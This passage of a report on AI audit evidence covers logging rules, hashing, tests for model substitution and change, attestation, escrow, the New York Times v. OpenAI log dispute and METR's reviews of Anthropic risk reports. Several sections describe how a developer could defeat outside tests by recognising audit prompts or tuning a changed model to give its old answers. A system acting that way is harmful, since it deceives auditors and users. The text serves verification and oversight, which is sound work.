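Inspect also lets users correct a score after the test and keeps a trail of such edits. The trail helps when everyone is honest, but a user can also open a log, change it and save it over the original, so the auditor should still give someone a hash of the log beforehand. The log should also include the version of Inspect that wrote it, because the logging software can have bugs. The UK AI Security Institute fixed one in which a field cleared during a score edit later appeared as unchanged.

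STREAM and Audit Cards, two proposals from 2025, standardize what a published report should include. Abraham and Bucknall describe STREAM as a reporting standard for tests of frontier models' capabilities, and Audit Cards as a structured account of an evaluation's context and method. Neither replaces a log, because a reader can learn from a good report how many runs an auditor made but can't inspect them.

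International standards work has concentrated on systems in use, which is the part that auditors cannot record. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft from the international and European standards bodies, covers what should trigger a log entry (such as a user's request, a software error or signs of an attack), what information to store, and how third parties can get access. According to its introduction, nobody can fully know what to log until a system is running. By June 2026, the draft had reached its last stage before approval, while a companion standard for the EU's AI Act was still out for comment (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The companion is due in May 2027 (catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, 2026).

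*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems the article does not list specific fields, so a company might comply without saving every filter decision. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the database searched and the input that led to a match. Even for these systems, the article does not mention the confidence threshold, which was the main issue between Amazon and the ACLU.

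Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). They must keep technical documentation for ten years (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). Three years after a disputed answer, a regulator could therefore still read how the system was designed, but the log of the answer might be gone. The six-month minimum is also shorter than the year between Facchini's first two tests.

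None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date for systems built into regulated products than for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, so many of the models in this report's disputes would fall outside these articles.

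International Standard on Auditing 230 requires financial auditors to keep a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. Once the file is complete, they may not delete anything from it until the retention period ends, normally at least five years after their report. AI auditors could apply the same test by asking a colleague from outside the project to work out the published failure rate from the log. If the colleague has to ask which answers counted, the log is incomplete.

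| Format or rule | Whose records | How long to keep them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | The tester's | The tester decides | In use, voluntary |
| STREAM and Audit Cards | The published report | Not a retention rule | Proposals from 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Those of the system in use | Left to law and contracts in practice | Final draft in June 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | The high-risk system's | At least six months | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
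| AI Act, Article 18 | The supplier's documentation | Ten years | Same dates |
| ISA 230 | The financial auditor's | Normally at least five years | In force, but not for AI audits |

### Privacy, dangerous content and storage

A chatbot's usage logs contain people's health worries, private messages and business secrets. Deleting them early protects users but destroys the developer's half of the evidence. An auditor's test questions usually describe invented people, so a developer could delete its customers' conversations on schedule and still keep the entries for the request numbers in the auditor's report. Audits that use real people's records, such as the mortgage and hospital data in Zhang and Chu's study, need more care.

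Some logs are dangerous to publish. If a model gives working attack code, the transcript that proves the finding also contains the code. The auditor can withhold such entries without breaking the chain by hashing each entry first and building the chain from those hashes:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*r*ᵢ))

A reader who receives only the hash of entry 57 can still check the whole chain, and a trusted expert who receives the text can confirm that it is the entry the auditor logged. If the withheld text is short, someone could work it out by hashing every plausible dose and seeing which one matches, so the auditor should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

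The 200 questions and answers in the painkiller audit would take up less space than a few photographs, but logs of agents can need substantial storage. An agent normally sends its whole history to the model again at every step, so if each step adds one message, the complete requests for a 100-step task contain 5,050 messages rather than 100. The UK AI Security Institute warns that log files can reach several gigabytes. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once and compress the files better, which has made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller. Auditors can therefore often keep complete logs of agents instead of choosing in advance which steps might matter in a dispute.

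## Checking which model gave an answer

The model name in an audit log shows only which model the developer says it used. If a dispute is about which model gave an answer, an auditor can look for better evidence in the answers without anyone's help. Stronger proofs exist, but the developer usually has to build them into its service before the model gives the disputed answer.

Asking a model what it is, the most obvious check, works poorly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models such questions 500 times each in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The models named at most their family and developer, and fewer than 5% of questions about size or number format got a reliable answer. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" made other models much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

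### Comparing answers then and now

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a method that compares many answers to the same prompts. In a dispute it would work like this:

1. The auditor takes the original answers from the log.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts again, with the same settings, and collects as many new answers.
3. A program computes the distance between the two sets.
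4. The program mixes the sets, deals the answers at random into two new groups and computes the distance again. It repeats this many times, for example 1,000. If hardly any reshuffled distance is as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simple form, the distance is

*D* = *S*(then, then) + *S*(now, now) − 2 × *S*(then, now)

where *S* is the average similarity of two answers, one drawn from each of the sets in brackets. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If one unchanged model wrote both sets, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and *D* is close to zero.

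Suppose a chatbot answers a question with a single dose. In September, nine of 10 answers were 240 and one was 200, while in October there were five of each. Two random draws from the September answers match 82% of the time, two from October 50%, and one from each month 50%, so *D* is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. Randomly reshuffling the 20 answers between the two months gives a *D* at least this large 14% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out chance. With 20 answers a month in the same proportions, this would happen 1.4% of the time.

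Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. They altered five open-weight models by storing the weights in coarser number formats or by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and have released their code and a million answers so others can check the method.

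The same test could have helped with Reflection 70B. Testers with access to the private API could have compared its answers with those of the posted weights, and then with Claude's.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test covers only the prompts sampled and that passing it does not certify that a service is faithful.

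### Cheap tests for continuous monitoring

An auditor needs enough old answers to compare with new ones, so someone has to start monitoring before the dispute. Hourly model equality tests would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 14 cents a year.

They sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of numerical noise, so the researchers averaged each token's value over several requests. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* and there are *k* tokens, the distance is

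(1/*k*) × Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ(then) − *a*ᵢ(now)|

and reshuffling again shows whether it is larger than chance would explain. In laboratory tests this could detect a single step of further training.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That fits the suspicion that many system_fingerprint changes are minor, although the fingerprint data come from a later period. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

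*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects changes to a model from its text output alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities. The test uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other because of rounding noise. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, after which the model returns only one of them.

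To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five of these prompts three times a day, and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint. But the test works best at or near temperature 0, and that setting has no effect on some newer models.

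Monitoring can correct a developer that honestly believes nothing has changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. However, none of these tests shows what changed, because new weights, a new system prompt and a different type of chip can all produce the same result.

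### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

To check whether a reseller substituted a different model, an auditor needs a test that ignores small changes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses obscure facts. Most models know the same common facts, and a model asked about something far too obscure gives a different guess each time. For some questions between these extremes, a model repeatedly gives the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. For example, GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

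The auditor collects a few hundred such questions from the official API and asks them again to see how often the genuine model contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate was 1.3% of 224 questions. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. The auditor then puts the questions to the reseller. If *k* of *n* usable answers differ from the stored ones, and *p*₀ is the upper limit of 4.4%, the probability of at least that many differences from the genuine model is at most

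Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*₀ʲ (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* questions from *n*. One platform's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" gave different answers to 43.8% of the questions, far more than chance could explain.

In controlled tests, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another in the same or a lower price tier. They raised no false alarms in 44 retests of genuine endpoints. On eleven resale platforms, they flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, including 10 sold as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the cheaper version failed on five of them while the more expensive one failed on one. A failure shows that an endpoint's answers don't match the official API's but doesn't show why, and the researchers do not call it proof of fraud. A test of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried,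 cost about 67 cents, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

Fang and colleagues' method did not flag any of nine endpoints that served compressed versions of the right model, so it can help in a dispute about whether a different model was substituted, but not in one about compression. Model equality testing, by contrast, can be too sensitive. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, temperature and added documents of five genuine models, it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while their own method raised none. They designed both the comparison and one of the methods being compared, so an independent repetition would be useful.

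### Checking how much a model reasoned

A reseller can serve the right model and still alter the result by changing how much the model reasons before answering. Many models let the user set this level, and the dispute over o3's mathematics score was partly about computing budget. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, tested whether resellers deliver the level a customer requests.

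The auditor sends each new puzzle twice, once at the level the customer pays for and once at a lower level, in random order. A program grades both answers. If the reseller secretly treats the two requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

To measure the evidence, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction *f* of the current sum on the paid answer each time. Ties change nothing. If the game is fair, the gambler's money does not grow on average. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the average over all fractions between 0 and 1 is

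*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)ʷ (1 − *f*)ˡ d*f*

The auditor certifies the service once *E* reaches 20. A service that treats both requests alike has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level, however often the auditor checks. Seven straight wins raise *E* to 31.9, but six raise it only to 18.1, so the few audits the paper lists as certified after six pairs do not fit its default formula.

The test worked on 20 of 27 models. It could not distinguish the effort levels of six others, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose low settings did as well as the high ones on puzzles that a program can grade. A single audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. On seven resale services, 69 of 89 audits led to certification, and six of the services failed at least one audit. In 9 of the 20 failures, the answers seemed to come from too little reasoning. In the other 11, the cheaper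 request seemed to get more reasoning than the customer requested, which can raise the bill.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on four dates through a channel that passed requests on unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87%, and the gap between its accuracy at high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. They conclude that official models vary over time and that comparisons with old reference answers can make an honest reseller look dishonest.

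Their data only weakly support the first point, because they report no significance test. Claude Sonnet 5's gap was 20 points on 10 November and 27 the next day, so sampling alone may produce such swings. Each audit also stopped as soon as it had enough evidence, which tends to exaggerate the gap on days when the test ends early. Fang and colleagues have better evidence from a different test. In September 2026, GLM-5 contradicted its answers from March on 16.5% of their questions, up from 4.2%, while ten other models stayed consistent.

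### Where outside tests fail

Subtle substitutions are hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish the answers of full-precision models from those of 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Model equality testing detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, compared with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report for a wider mix of alterations. It did better on larger models, but when the researchers mixed answers from both versions and only 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test was no better than chance.

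Mixing also weakens newer methods. In simulations, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds of questions to detect a cheap substitute 95% of the time, and the substitute had to answer at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats mixing as a separate problem and tries both to detect the substitute and to estimate its share of requests.

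A company that recognizes test prompts can defeat the test by answering them with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. A lone "x" every hour is easy to recognize. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which a developer changes a model and then tunes it to give its old answers to the prompts an auditor is likely to use. Even unlimited queries would not expose the change if the developer had anticipated them well enough.

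Fresh questions in ordinary wording are harder for the developer to recognize as a test. Fang and colleagues rewrote their questions in four formats and still detected all ten substitutions they tried with each format. But in a dispute, the auditor normally gives the developer the original prompts to rerun, and the developer can recognize them from then on. The auditor could hold back a random part of the set and use it later to test for changes.

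The available reference limits what an auditor can check. Auditors test a reseller by comparing its answers with the official API's, and an open-weight model by comparing its answers with those from the published weights. A closed model has no reference outside the developer's control, so an outsider can check whether a snapshot's behaviour has changed since monitoring began, but not whether the snapshot was ever the model in the developer's safety report.

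### Signed answers from protected hardware

Attestation can fill that gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs software in isolation and that even the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. NVIDIA has built this into its recent data-centre chips. A service designed for audits could use it in four steps:

1. Before the audit, the developer commits to a model by publishing hashes of its weights and serving software.
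2. The protected hardware loads both, computes their hashes itself and runs the model.
3. It signs a statement containing those hashes, hashes of the question and answer, and a random number the auditor has just sent. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old statement.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.

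If everything matches, the committed weights and software produced that answer, and the developer does not have to reveal the weights. An auditor who gets the same hashes in September and December knows that both tests reached the same weights and software, which matching answers alone could not prove. A system prompt, filter or search tool is covered only if the signed statement includes it.

The auditor no longer has to trust the developer's account of what ran, but must trust the chip maker and the security of its design. Someone must also inspect the hashed software, because a program that forwarded difficult questions to another model would also have a valid hash. Cai and colleagues suggest open-source serving software for this reason.

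The measured slowdown is small. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip, with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Frontier models are much larger and run on many chips at once, so the slowdown for them could be different.

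In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis discussed attestation as a possible solution. They called OpenAI's system_fingerprint the most granular mechanism then available, which suggests that no large developer's API offered signed answers. It is unclear whether any has added them since.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with mathematics instead of special chips. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that these weights turn this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the weights. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the program that implements it, but not the developer's machines or a chip maker.

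Producing the proofs is slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues report in their paper on log probabilities that by 2024 a system called zkLLM could produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a language model with 13 billion parameters in several minutes. They consider this far too expensive for a busy commercial service.

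Settling a dispute requires far fewer proofs than proving every answer a service gives. If a proof took five minutes and covered a whole answer, proving the six dangerous answers in the painkiller example would take half an hour. The obstacle is that the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The developer would also have to commit to the model's weights before the audit. Otherwise it could produce a valid proof that a different model gives a harmless answer.

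### Replaying a logged run

The third approach is to run the model again and check the log token by token. This requires the weights, the full input, the settings and the seed. Chauvin and colleagues describe one such method, Token-DiFR, in their paper on border inputs. It compares a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same seed.

If a checker reran the whole answer, one different token could change all the text after it. The checker can instead give the model the logged text up to each point and recompute only the next token. If the auditor's log contains the dangerous 2400 from the earlier dosing example, the model could have produced it at temperature 1 only with a draw above 0.971.

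- If the seed gives a draw of 0.985, the replay supports the log.
- If it gives 0.400, the model should have written 240. Rounding cannot explain so large a gap, so either the entry is false or a different configuration produced it.
- If it gives 0.9711, a tiny difference in arithmetic could tip the result either way, and the checker should not count it against anyone.

The two sides need to agree on this tolerance beforehand, preferably after replaying genuine answers on several kinds of machine to see how much the numbers vary. If the checker has the same chips and batch-invariant software, they may not need a tolerance. The basic computation required for a replay is about one more run of the disputed answers.

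TOPLOC, a method from 2025, has the service store a compact code computed from the model's intermediate values. A checker with the model's weights can later confirm that the code matches, and the code is designed to tolerate small numerical differences. In the paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues write that proofs made this way need far fewer computing resources, but that the company has to cooperate.

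A replay proves that a given set of weights produces the answer with a given seed, but not that the service gave that answer on the day of the audit, or that the auditor found it without trying many seeds. The auditor of an open-weight model can invite anyone to repeat the check. With a closed model, everyone else has to trust whoever holds the weights, unless a hash from the time of the audit shows that the replay used the right file. Best-effort seeds, such as those offered by OpenAI and Google, are not enough for an exact replay.

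### Matching the check to the dispute

These methods can help show which model gave an answer, but not whether the test was fair. For example, a signed record might prove that the right model wrote all six answers about painkillers that were graded as dangerous, but the finding would still be wrong if the grading script had misread them.

| Disputed statement | Suitable check | What the result can show |
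|---|---|---|
| "That was not our model", about a reseller | KBF questions, with the official API as reference | A large mismatch supports the developer, but does not identify the cause |
| "That was not our model", about the official API | Attestation | A valid signature refutes the developer. Without one, its own logs are the main evidence |
| "The model has changed since" | Model equality testing on logged and new answers, or monitoring that began before the dispute | A clear difference shows that the service changed, but not which part |
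| "Nothing has changed" | Attestation at both dates | Matching hashes prove it for everything they cover. Passing a statistical test does not |
| "The host runs a compressed copy" | Probabilities compared with those of the original weights, or attestation | A consistent difference in probabilities supports the claim, if noise and settings cannot explain it |
| "You tested it with too little reasoning" | The paired effort test | Certification shows that the service gave the paid request more reasoning than the low-effort one |
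| "The auditor invented the transcript" | Replay with the logged seed, or a signed answer | A match shows that the model can give the answer. Only a signature shows that the service gave it |
| "Our published score is for the model we sell" | A hash published with the score, then attestation or a zero-knowledge proof for customers' answers | Matching commitments link the two, if somebody trusted confirmed which model earned the score |

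## Evidence escrow and the preservation of evidence

A hash or a signed statement can identify the model that gave an answer, but someone still has to keep the model, the questions and the answers. Neither the auditor nor the developer is an ideal keeper. If the auditor publishes its test questions, the developer can train the model on them or block them, and a later rerun will find no problem. If the auditor keeps them secret, nobody else can check the finding, which was part of Amazon's complaint about the ACLU's test. When the model is closed, only the developer has the version the auditor tested.

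In evidence escrow, the auditor and the developer both deposit their evidence with a neutral holder. The holder releases the evidence, or runs tests with it, under conditions both sides agreed to beforehand.

### Committing to a file without showing it

Part of the job needs no holder. On the day of the test, the auditor can publish a hash of its questions, answers and grading code, and the developer can publish a hash of the model and its configuration. If *x* is the file and *s* a secret random number, the published code is

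*c* = *H*(*s*, *x*)

Months later, the owner reveals *s* and *x*, and anyone can recompute *c* to check that *x* hasn't changed. The auditor therefore can't swap in different questions, and the developer can't pass off a retrained model as the old one.

Publishing a hash doesn't prevent selective reporting. An auditor could publish hashes of ten versions of its results and later reveal only the most convenient version. Hashes look random, so nobody would know that the ten belonged to the same audit. A hash also can't restore a lost file. If the developer deletes the old weights, nobody can run that version of the model, even though its hash is still public.

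### How an escrow would work

A holder that accepts one dated deposit per audit closes both gaps. For a hosted model, it would need the following.

| Depositor | Material | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Test questions, including some it has never sent to the developer | Repeating the test, and checking whether a fix works on new questions |
| Auditor | Raw answers and the audit log | Showing what the auditor saw |
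| Auditor | Grading code and instructions for human graders | Recounting the failures |
| Developer | Weights of the tested snapshot | Running the old model |
| Developer | System prompt, filters, settings and serving software | Running it as customers met it |

The arrangement could then work like this:

1. Before the test, both sides name the holder and agree on the number of reruns, the margin for calling two results equal, and the events that trigger a release.
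2. On the day of the test they make their deposits and publish the hashes. The developer should deposit the model before it learns the result, because afterwards it would have a reason to deposit a safer one.
3. The holder recomputes the hashes and puts some of the auditor's logged questions to the deposited model. If the answers differ from the log by more than chance would explain, the deposit is wrong or incomplete, or the log is.
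4. The holder keeps everything sealed until a trigger occurs. This could be a public denial of the finding, a joint request, a regulator's order or a fixed date.
5. The holder, or a tester whom both sides accept, reruns the test and publishes the result. The auditor never receives the weights, and the developer never receives the sealed questions.

An auditor who works without the developer's cooperation, as the ACLU did, can deposit only its own half of the evidence. The developer's half would exist only if the developer routinely archived and hashed every release.

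### A fix after notice

Suppose the auditor in the painkiller example writes 400 questions about doses for children and publishes a hash of each. It uses that evening's lottery numbers to select 200 of them, so it can't save the hardest questions for later. On 14 October it asks the chatbot those 200 questions and gets 6 dangerous answers. The developer deposits the snapshot the same day. The auditor never sends the other 200 questions to the service, because the developer could read them in its logs.

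On 20 October the auditor sends the developer its findings and the 200 questions. Three days later the developer adds a filter. On 2 November it reruns the questions, gets no dangerous answers and publicly announces that it could not reproduce the finding, which triggers the escrow. The developer also deposits the current version, so that the holder can test both versions without sending the sealed questions to the live service.

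| System | Dangerous answers to the 200 disclosed questions | Dangerous answers to the 200 sealed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of 14 October | 7 | 5 |
| Current version with the filter | 0 | 6 |

The snapshot results support the auditor. The results for the current version suggest that the filter recognizes the disclosed questions but offers little protection to a parent who asks something else. If it worked equally well on both sets, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that all six dangerous answers would be to sealed questions.

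Other results would have favoured the developer. If the sealed questions had also produced no dangerous answers, the finding would still have been right about 14 October, but the developer could fairly have said it had fixed the problem, because 200 clean answers in a row would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the rate were still 3%. If a genuine snapshot had given 400 clean answers, the auditor would have had to explain its original six dangerous ones.

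The developer may have acted in good faith throughout. Parents would want it to fix a dangerous fault within three days, and the engineer who reran the test may not have known about the filter.

### Source-code escrow and sealed test sets

Businesses have used a similar arrangement with software for decades. A supplier deposits its source code with a specialist firm, and a customer who depends on the program can get the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. Since a deposit may be incomplete, some of these firms offer to check it by building the program from the deposited files, and an AI escrow would need the same check.

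In software escrow, the supplier updates the deposit with each release because the customer wants a working current version. Resolving a dispute over an audit requires the version that was audited, so the holder must not let a newer one overwrite it. The software customer also receives the code itself, while an auditor needs only the results of a rerun.

With a sealed test set, the organizer keeps the questions secret and developers submit their systems for testing, as in NIST's face recognition studies. This stops developers from tuning a product to the questions, but it doesn't preserve the system that was tested. It also works only if the organizer runs the software on its own machines. Questions sent to a commercial API reach the developer with the first request, even if the developer has promised not to look at them.

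### Proposals for AI escrow

Public sources show no evidence escrow for AI audits in operation as of December 2026, though there are proposals. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an event page from the research organization FAR.AI, describes growing interest in giving third parties trustworthy evidence without access to the model's weights.

*Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers include a hash in the name of each deployed model. They would record their own safety tests inside protected hardware, with complete transcripts, and place an identical copy of the model in escrow. The copy would become public on a schedule fixed in advance, for instance once public models are more capable in every area of risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the old safety report. The prospect of such checks would deter false reports, but they would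 come too late to settle a dispute about a product that people are using now.

*Auditor in a box*, another LessWrong post, largely replaces the human holder with protected hardware. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the computations and the outputs to release. They encrypt their data and send it to the hardware, which carries out the plan and gives each side only the agreed outputs. Neither side can read the other's data or change the plan alone. A language model running on the hardware may do some of the judging. Its weights are public, so each side can check its own copy beforehand, but can also look for inputs that fool it. The design relies on the hardware, its attestation and the model's judgment, so two parties who distrust the model would still need a person.

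The largest models run on machines and software built for them, which an escrow holder may not have. The model could instead stay in the developer's data centre, where an inspector would supervise the test and make sure the developer deletes the auditor's questions afterwards.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

Without an escrow, a court can order the parties to keep and share evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. One exhibit contained 100 examples in which GPT-4, prompted with the beginning of an article, continued it almost word for word.

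OpenAI replied in February 2024 that The New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get copies of its articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still says that the Times manipulated prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation" and that people do not use ChatGPT this way. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

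The two arguments are about different claims. If the outputs are genuine, they prove that GPT-4 could reproduce articles, however many attempts it took, but they don't show how often ordinary users received such text. The best evidence of that was in users' conversations, which only OpenAI had.

OpenAI normally erased chats within about 30 days after users deleted them. In May 2025, almost 17 months into a lawsuit against the company, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order could not recover anything OpenAI had already erased. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its duty to keep new chats under the order ended in September 2025.

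The Times and OpenAI next disputed access to the logs. OpenAI said the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The final sample was 20 million conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It therefore covers the consumer product but not programs that other companies built on the API. Wang considered the logs relevant both to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*).

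OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the newspapers' content, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs*. If that figure is exact, about 2,000 conversations were related to it. Handing over all 20 million to find those 2,000 is a heavy intrusion, but 2,000 randomly drawn conversations would be good evidence of how often ChatGPT copied articles when users asked about them.

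The privacy objection was serious because people tell chatbots things that can identify them even without a name. The court required OpenAI to remove identifying details and restricted much of the data to lawyers. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how users would be at risk with both protections in place (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

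OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected the offer, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The offer would have exposed far fewer users, but the Times would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Even an honest search can miss things, as an AI agent did when it first searched Anthropic's security tests. A neutral holder could have run a search that both sides approved and released only the matches.

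In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Later logs would understate how often the unfiltered system copied articles. Wang put off a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions against OpenAI.

The Times and OpenAI have each accused the other of losing evidence. In November 2024 the Times's lawyers reported that OpenAI had erased search results from a machine it had provided for examining its training data. They did not allege that the erasure was intentional, but said the recovered files were unusable without their names and folders. OpenAI says the Times had requested the change that wiped the folders, that no actual data was lost, and that the Times only had to repeat its searches. It also says the Times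 deleted records of its own use of OpenAI's models. Neither incident would have mattered much if a neutral party had held a second copy.

The court has dismissed some claims, most recently in August 2026. In October it granted OpenAI's motion against a study that the plaintiffs had cited. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing this, and the plaintiffs withdrew it. OpenAI's chronology, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling in this case on the central question of whether the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. The chats remain confidential, so the public will learn their contents only through court filings or a judgment.

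### METR's reviews of Anthropic's private evidence

Lawyers for the Times could at least examine OpenAI's logs. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it often sees evidence that its readers cannot.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the danger that Anthropic's models would pursue harmful aims of their own, working only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Readers therefore got METR's full opinion without the examples behind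 part of it.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private reports differed in METR's November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

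The public sentence accurately described the figure, 1.97, as less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

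Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing all its safety evidence. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Both reasons are plausible, and a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if others obtained it. But the same redactions can also spare a company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell why a given passage was removed.

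METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers still know roughly what is missing. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. For an earlier report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redactions and judged whether Anthropic had labelled each one properly.

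Readers can also compare METR's estimate with public data, but those data leave out Anthropic's internal models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. Failing to reproduce METR's estimate from public data would therefore not refute it.

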